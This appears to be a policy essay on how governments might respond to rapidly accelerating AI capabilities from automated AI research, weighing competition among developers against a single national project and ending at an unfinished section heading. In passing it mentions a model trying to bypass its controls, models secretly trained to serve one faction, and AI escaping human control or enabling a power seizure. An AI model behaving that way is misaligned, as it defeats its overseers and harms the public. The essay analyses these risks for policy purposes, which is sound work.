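# Government policy toward a rapid jump in AI capabilities: competition, credible threats and targeted response

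## What is a rapid jump in AI capabilities, and is one under way?

A rapid jump in AI capabilities is an increase far above the previous trend, so that years of expected progress happen in months. The most discussed way this could happen is through the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over designing and training their successors, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. Governments could respond with a pause, a ban, a single national project or deterrence between states. They could instead keep several developers competing, identify specific threats as the evidence for each becomes credible, and respond to each with a targeted measure, without general limits on AI development. Whether this last approach is sensible depends a good deal on how fast AI is improving and how much of the improvement a government can see.

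### Developers, models and tests

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also belong to the group.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a large neural network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Post-training then trains the network to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led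 to a right answer more likely.

AI companies use compute, or processing power, for large training runs, for smaller experiments that test ideas for the next model, and for inference, which means running existing models. Quite a few arguments about acceleration depend on which of these uses an author has in mind.

Developers and outside evaluators test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Models soon master each benchmark, and scores on the harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones, so the scores can't be used to track progress over a long period. Researchers have two main ways around this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, grades tasks by how long they take a human expert and measures how long a task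 a model can handle.

### How AI could speed up AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful modern version of this argument. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural-network research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies under discussion.

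The loop begins when AI systems take on research tasks such as writing code, setting up experiments and reading the results. This can add a great deal of labour, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. A frontier developer employs thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues calculate that its compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code, which go into the next model. That model can do more of the research tasks and needs less compute for each, so the same chips can run a larger and more capable workforce, and the cycle repeats.

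The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

AI already does some of the work of developing AI. On Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, though lines of code are a poor proxy for research. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level; by August the figure was 26%. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at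 carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

### What slows the loop down

Economists have studied diminishing returns more than any other friction. Easy discoveries come first, so in many fields the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. AI progress could offset this if it enlarges the research workforce faster than discoveries get harder. Economists summarize this balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

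If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Suppose r is 1.5. Doubling the total research then multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.8. Because the researchers are software, the same chips can now run 2.8 times as many of them. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the last one, but with 2.8 times as much labour it takes only about 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

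Chan and colleagues report estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This projection relies heavily on limited data and a stylised model, as the paper acknowledges. It also assumes that people do no AI research, which is not the case in 2026.

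Compute for experiments is the next obstacle, and the evidence on it is mixed. Even a million automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. The limited data suggests that a software-driven explosion cannot happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to larger models, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

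Tasks that resist automation also limit the speedup. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the whole would go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI became. Chan and colleagues cite modelling in which fast enough automation overcomes this limit, but they have no data on which tasks will resist automation. Some steps also take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, though companies can improve an existing model through further post-training without waiting for a new run. Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Problems with checkable answers ease that shortage in mathematics and code, but probably less in biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and costly experiment.

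In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a GovAI preprint from October, Tadepalli (2026) models the loop task by task and finds two conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself if compute and human labour stay fixed. The share of research tasks that AI systems can do has to grow fast enough, and so does their efficiency, meaning how much research they do per unit of compute, on the tasks they have already taken over.

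Teaching AI systems new research tasks cannot substitute for making them cheaper to run, or the reverse. If they learned to do every research task but never got cheaper to run, a fixed stock of chips would support a fixed amount of research, while discoveries kept getting harder. If they kept getting cheaper but learned no new tasks, the work people still had to do would limit the pace of research.

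Tadepalli calibrates both rates with data on recent AI progress. He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is borderline. He then runs the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the runs. This result is closer to a finding that historical trends, fed into this model, leave the question open than to a forecast that an intelligence explosion has a 49% chance of happening. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, so better data on that rate would help most.

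The test is also demanding because it holds compute and staff fixed. In practice, companies keep adding chips, and a government would have to deal with a rapid jump whether or not the process could have sustained itself without more compute or staff.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

All of that is theory with some calibration. The most direct evidence about a real company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, here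 meaning AI that improves itself without human direction). METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out.

METR concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

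The benchmark part of the case comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports METR's view that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the ratio also drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic improved slowly before late 2025 and part of the apparent acceleration is catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself raises the possibility of a slow baseline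 and is also concerned that easily checked tasks exaggerate real improvement.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation. For the rest it relied on judgement, guessing that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 and that other causes were probably important in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that AI assistance lets people test many ideas they would once have skipped because setting up a single one could take up to two days, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast on average. METR rightly gave these answers little weight. Even if they were all accurate, staff working twelve times as fast and models improving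 twice as fast would be roughly what we would expect given the frictions.

One reason to be wary of METR's conclusions is that the public can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed this evidence on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

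Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, in what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as possibly the biggest offering ever. Rapid progress appeals to investors, although news of it may also draw regulators' attention. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned". Anthropic did invite it, but KSL reports that METR takes no payment for its work. METR does accept free model access and usage credits from the companies. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it a bit less likely that their expectations influenced the finding.

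If the estimate is right, two years of progress would take one year. That is a striking change, but progress would have to accelerate further to count as a rapid jump in the sense of years compressed into months. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the result.

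### How fast the length of tasks is doubling

METR's other measure is older and more public. Its researchers take tasks that range from software steps of a few seconds to research problems on which experts spend eight hours, establish how long each takes a person, and then find the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's 50% time horizon. Three figures for its doubling time are in circulation:

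- About 7 months, METR's original estimate. That is growth of roughly 3.3 times a year.
- 89 days, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026, for models since 2024. That would be about 17 times a year.
- About 4 months, or 8 times a year. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, arrived at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic also puts the doubling at roughly four months.

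Estimates differ partly because the pace has changed and partly because they measure the trend from different starting dates. METR's January release gave a doubling time of 131 days for the trend since 2023. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis of the same release, estimates tenfold growth a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

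The measure has limits that matter more as models improve. Results depend heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The test suite contains few long tasks, and by May 2026 METR was calling its own values above 16 hours unreliable. The best models had reached about that point, so the measure stopped giving clear results in the period of most interest. A horizon of some hours on tidy, gradable tasks also does not mean that a model can do a person's job for those hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar complaint about how people read the original study.

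A trend can also speed up without AI doing research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four metrics. The fourth showed no acceleration. Reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived over the same few months, so Epoch cannot cleanly separate the causes.

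### Doubts about an explosion

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Noah Smith, who doubts that the debate matters much for policy, summarises Naam's case in his newsletter Noahpinion. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI automates only short chunks of the research process. He expects diminishing returns, with each gain in capability adding less speed than the one before, and continued acceleration requiring exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

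The last of these points has held up least well. METR's data from unreleased models, published two months later, is evidence against it, even with wide margins of error. On the first point, Naam and METR are closer than they might seem, since Anthropic's staff told METR that research speeds up mainly through AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions are still in the minority.

Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but add, according to Noahpinion's summary, that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This seems right and important, but it doesn't settle the question, because r can stay above 1 as ideas get harder to find if the automated workforce grows faster still. They disagree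 with the more bullish estimates about magnitudes, and both sides have little data.

People also disagree about what kind of work AI research is. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects progress to become radically faster, thinks it resembles mathematics because researchers can check results, which makes it possible to train models to do it, and because persistent researchers can still make easy discoveries by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Salvaggio points to an experiment that suggests otherwise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to judge the results. The agents coped with the engineering, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would answer the question and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. The experiment is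 limited evidence on its own, since it covered only two case studies and Anthropic has trained newer models since, but Anthropic's own account describes the same weakness.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, thinks the debate confuses two kinds of recursion, which he calls weak and strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the materials for more railways, and smiths used iron to make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. Ball finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none of strong recursion. He notes that METR measured well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people very often specify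 them.

His other objection, which may be the better one, is that METR excluded growth in training compute as the cause, but the AI systems that write code and design experiments run on inference compute, which every frontier developer has expanded enormously. If this expansion drives the speed-up, the speed-up is real, but Anthropic's spending on compute is producing it, and it might last only as long as spending on chips keeps growing. It would then not be self-sustaining in Tadepalli's sense, which assumes that compute stays fixed.

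Ball argues against banning the use of AI for AI research, and his employer has an obvious interest in any rule about the practice. Yet he grants that weak recursion alone could make frontier capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than they ever have. A rapid jump therefore doesn't require strong recursion. With strong recursion, humans would also lose practical control over how AI systems develop, and Ball supports laws to prevent that.

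### What a government can see from outside

A government with no special access can test released models, follow public benchmarks and read what the companies publish. Mowshowitz concedes that, from released models alone, one can argue that 2026 brought a single step up, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models suggest a lasting change of trend, so anyone who tracks only releases sees the acceleration late. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

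Company reports help less than one would hope. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review, by METR (2026) in May, found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Perhaps the plainest public warning came in an amended filing for Anthropic's share offering, in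 which, as Ball reports, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

Companies withhold roughly the information outsiders would need to tell whether the loop will take off: how much of the research AI does, how a company divides its compute between experiments and automated researchers, and how quickly efficiency improves. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting requirements either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators a company must report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agrees that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a sense of the pace. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he still defends the redactions on the grounds that the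 details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That argument weighs against publishing the details, but much less against showing them to a government in confidence, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A subpoena would still cover only one of several developers, and METR saw its data only because Anthropic had invited it in.

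## Why keep several developers competing during a jump?

If Anthropic, or whichever developer automates its research best, could turn a few months' head start into a permanent one, a government would depend on one supplier for the world's most capable systems, and nobody outside that company could match or check them. The case for keeping several developers at or near the frontier starts from this worry, but it also includes arguments about failures, prices and innovation that would hold without it.

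### Who controls the strongest systems

The main alternative is to merge the leading companies' work into one government-backed project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two options for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It concludes that merging is probably bad on balance because merging would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this conclusion is.

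A company with competitors has to sell its good models or lose customers to rivals, so people outside the company get systems not far behind the ones its own staff use. Whoever runs a single project has no such pressure to sell and could keep the best systems for themselves. They could also hide tampering more easily. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or faction while it appears to serve everybody, and rival developers are among the few outsiders with the skill to notice. Any AGI developer will probably work closely with the US government, but a president could control a single project much more tightly than several companies. In the worst case, a small group uses AI that it alone controls to seize power permanently.

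One objection is that the founders of a single project could write checks into its charter, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or forbidding it to lobby politicians. Forethought replies that a powerful project could later drop these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to compete to survive. This is a good reply as long as the competition lasts. It is weaker when the concern is the government itself, which can pressure five companies as well as one.

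Supporters of a single project point mainly to security and China. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences. Pooling chips might widen the American lead, which would leave time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by centralising too and by trying harder to steal the models, and politicians would find it hard to pause a project they had justified as a race. Forethought can't tell which effects would be larger.

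The note's conclusion also depends on how it ranks the dangers. It puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, which it describes as lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate, who also thinks competition erodes safety, could accept the note's whole analysis of power and still prefer one project.

### Rivals as critics and as backups

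Developers have the expertise and motive to find faults in their competitors' systems. Forethought adds that competition may lead companies to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. But customers often can't tell which products are safer. They may notice that a chatbot makes things up, but not that an unreleased model tried to bypass its controls. Competitors can't see that either, and in a jump driven by automated research, the most capable models might stay inside a company for months. Inspectors with a right of entry would probably be more useful than competitors for checking those models.

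Having several developers also means that a failure at one need not stop everything. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Corrigan (2025) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a warning. A fault at one security company disabled systems at airports, hospitals and government agencies. If hospitals and power companies all relied on one AI developer, a bad update or a break-in there could affect all of them at once.

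This works only if the developers don't fail together. Corrigan worries about a "digital monoculture", in which a few companies build nearly identical technology with the same blind spots, and thinks the American market for large models already looks somewhat like one. Most developers also rent computing power from at least one of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together held about two thirds of the cloud market in early 2024.

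More developers also give thieves more targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a 5% chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is 23%, compared with 5% for a single project with equally good security. The chance that all five models are stolen is about one in three million. Having several developers helps protect against outages, but the risk that a stolen model could help build weapons is a reason to want fewer developers, or much better security at each. Forethought thinks the government could provide or require good enough security for several projects, though its note disclaims expertise on this.

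### Prices, defence and technical variety

Price cuts in November 2026 support the claim that competition lowers prices. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, which was 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Better algorithms and chips would have cut costs anyway, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings.

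It is harder to show that competition spreads defensive uses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Anthropic had given partners early access so that they could fix bugs before the public release. This looks like a success for defenders, but one developer achieved it with a restricted release, and a single national project could have done the same. Competition has since given defenders another supplier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers approved security customers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Lower prices for general models help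 attackers as well as defenders.

Corrigan's best example of why technical variety needs competition is Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. AT&T had invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept them off the market because it feared they would undermine its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced the company to license more than 7,800 patents, and economists estimate that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. A single AI project might likewise shelve a safer or cheaper method that threatened the approach its managers had chosen.

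On the other hand, monopoly profits helped pay for Bell Labs. Corrigan cites a well-known economic study that found an inverted U, in which competition raises innovation up to a point and then lowers it, because thin profits leave less money for research and rivals copy quickly. Having several companies also doesn't guarantee several approaches. American developers had spent years building ever larger language models in much the same way when DeepSeek, a Chinese company that export controls had kept short of chips, surprised them with a more efficient method. And anyone who thinks AI is already improving too fast will see faster innovation as a drawback.

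### How contested the frontier is

All of this assumes that several developers are near the frontier. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index over time. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

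The Decoder describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was. Epoch AI counted changes in the top model, not the top company, and often one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Some of the changes were also tiny. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 in October 2025 with a score less than half a point higher, although the uncertainty range for each model spans nine or ten points. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but in a later version of Epoch AI's table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3.

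The scores are better evidence that the developers are close in capability than that the lead keeps changing hands. In that table, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic score about 161, Google's and Meta's about 155, Alibaba's 153 and xAI's 149. Google's best model in June was therefore roughly level with OpenAI's best from the previous December. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google had narrowed the gap by October, and that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity.

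Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index after OpenAI's new release. On Artificial Analysis's separate index, GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 and just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. So two or three companies lead, and others are perhaps half a year behind. The leading group is small, but still some way from a monopoly.

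### Does leapfrogging rule out a rapid takeoff?

In August 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then a White House special adviser, drew a much larger conclusion from this kind of evidence, that forecasts of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered his post, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full. Sacks argued that the forecasts had predicted a leading model that would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the top models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and developed different strengths. He also thought that having several strong private companies made it harder for corporate and state power to combine in censorship and control. He added that the race was dynamic and that this could change.

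Most of his description still holds. Companies keep overtaking one another, and some specialisation remains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

His inference has held up less well, because leapfrogging is evidence against one developer pulling far ahead but tells us little about whether the whole group is speeding up. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while OpenAI and Google stayed close. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, though they rightly caution that it is only one data point.

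The closeness of the field in 2026 is weak evidence that it would stay close during a jump. Suppose a rival is always two months behind the leader. If the pace of progress rose tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, the rival's gap would grow from two months of progress at today's rate to 20, and the leader might have abilities against which the rival had no defence.

### One project, licensed developers or an open field

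A government could put AI development into one national project, license only a few companies to train frontier models, or let anyone with the money train them. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has tried the first two options with frontier AI.

| | One national project | A few licensed developers | An open field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | Likely, unless the checks in its charter hold | Harder, though licences give the government power over every developer | Hardest at the start, but one company could still pull away |
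| Exposing failures | Official inspectors and internal critics | Rivals and inspectors | Many critics, few with access to unreleased models |
| One developer fails | Everything may stop | Others carry on if they don't share the fault | Others carry on, with more substitutes |
| Theft of models | Fewest targets, but the most tempting one | Several targets, with security the government can enforce | Many targets and uneven security |
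| Prices and defensive use | Depends on policy | Some pressure to cut prices | Strongest pressure to cut prices, for attackers too |
| Technical variety | Least | Moderate, if licensees differ | Most, though few can afford frontier training |

Licensing a few developers looks like a reasonable compromise on these points, but it has the large drawback that the licensing body decides who may compete. The details of an arrangement could easily matter more than its category. Forethought agrees and sketches a public project that does only pretraining and safety testing and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. That would keep competition in products but not in the training of the strongest systems. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by several governments, which would spread political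 control more widely than a national project but would still lack commercial rivals.

### What a government can do to sustain competition

Corrigan wrote in May 2025 that the AI market was likely to become less competitive by default. He recommends more competition among suppliers of compute, fairer conditions for building models and applications, and open distribution channels. He is concerned that companies at one level of the industry can squeeze companies at another. Google owns data centres, designs chips, trains models and controls an app store. When Corrigan wrote, Anthropic rented most of its compute from outside companies, some of which also competed with it.

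Access to compute probably matters most, because a company without it can't train a frontier model. A government could pay for public computing facilities, or require cloud companies to serve rival developers on the same terms as their own teams. Interoperability would also help. If models accepted requests in a common format and customers could take their data with them, a hospital could change supplier without rebuilding its software, and a new developer would need only a somewhat better product to win it over.

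Merger control would have to cover partnerships as well as takeovers. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, in cash and cloud credits. According to Corrigan, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud supplier, received an exclusive licence to use its models in Microsoft's own products, and was to get 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered the investment and 49% after that. The deal gave Microsoft a great deal of influence over a potential rival without a takeover. But OpenAI was spending an estimated $700,000 a day to run ChatGPT and had almost no revenue, so blocking the deal might have left one fewer frontier developer.

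An antitrust case can take years, while a jump might take months, so antitrust is mostly useful for deciding which companies are in the race when a jump begins. For the jump itself, Forethought proposes that a government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also make the leader sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. Both measures would limit how far ahead one company could get, and Forethought thinks that with outside oversight they could make a decisive lead very unlikely. That seems optimistic to me, because the government would have to enforce them against a company that was quickly becoming more powerful. Selling parameters would also give thieves more places to steal strong models from.

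### Safety rules and new entrants

Safety rules can weaken competition if they cost every company about the same. Suppose a rule requires each AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork. An incumbent that spends $20 billion a year would use 0.1% of its budget to comply. For a challenger that spends $1 billion to reach the frontier, the share would be 2%, which is a burden but unlikely to stop it. A start-up with $40 million would have to spend half its money, and would probably close or sell itself to the incumbent.

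The harm in this example falls mainly on small companies, few of which could train a frontier model anyway. A rule that applied only above a certain level of spending would spare them with little loss of safety if dangerous capabilities remained expensive to build, but DeepSeek's efficient methods are a reason to doubt that they will. A better design might give every new model a cheap screening test and require the full $20 million programme only for those that show dangerous capabilities, though the screening would have to catch them reliably.

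Sacks has objected to this kind of oversight as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies, as the makers of large passenger jets show, so his reply doesn't settle whether new developers could still enter.

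Delay may hurt entrants more than fees do. If approval of a new model takes six months, an incumbent can keep earning money from the models it already sells, while the challenger in the example spends $500 million waiting. A regulator could reduce this harm by committing to a deadline for each decision and paying for the tests itself, so that a company's chance of approval doesn't depend on how long it can afford to wait.

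## Does competition make a jump more dangerous?

A developer that spends two extra months testing a model may lose customers, and perhaps its place at the frontier, to a rival that doesn't. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may do less safety work than any of them would like. A jump would make this worse, because a two-month delay would put a developer much further behind and a mistake could do more harm.

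### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

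Suppose team A has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.9, while team B has capability 0.5 and chooses safety 0.7. A scores −0.3 and B scores −0.2, so B wins despite being less capable. The chance of disaster is 0.3, whereas it would have been 0.1 if A had won.

If A knew all this, it would cut its own safety to retake the lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

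When the teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable one always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead is 0.1 and e is 1, A cuts its safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 0.9, far worse than in the first example. If e is 0.5, A's safety is 0.2. B could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.1, which would give it about a one in ten chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win, it has a one in five chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of about 0.1 for B, so it has no reason to cut further.

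The authors also work out the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. With µ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
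| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the danger in every row. Information also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. However, adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

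These percentages depend heavily on the model's set-up, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, there is one race, the winner takes everything, and safety work always slows a team down. No customer, court or regulator rewards a careful team. In 2026, a company that loses one round can win the next a few weeks later, and some safety work also improves the product. But if a lead could become permanent, the prize for finishing first would be much closer to the prize in the model. In one respect, real competition may even be more dangerous than the model's, because the model's teams lose everything in a disaster, whereas a real company might survive one that mostly hurts other people.

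Governments need figures on developers' progress, but the finding about information suggests that publishing them may make rivals race harder if they learn they are nearly level. This is another reason for developers to show sensitive measurements to a regulator in confidence, though a modest one, since companies can already test each other's released models.

### Evidence from the companies

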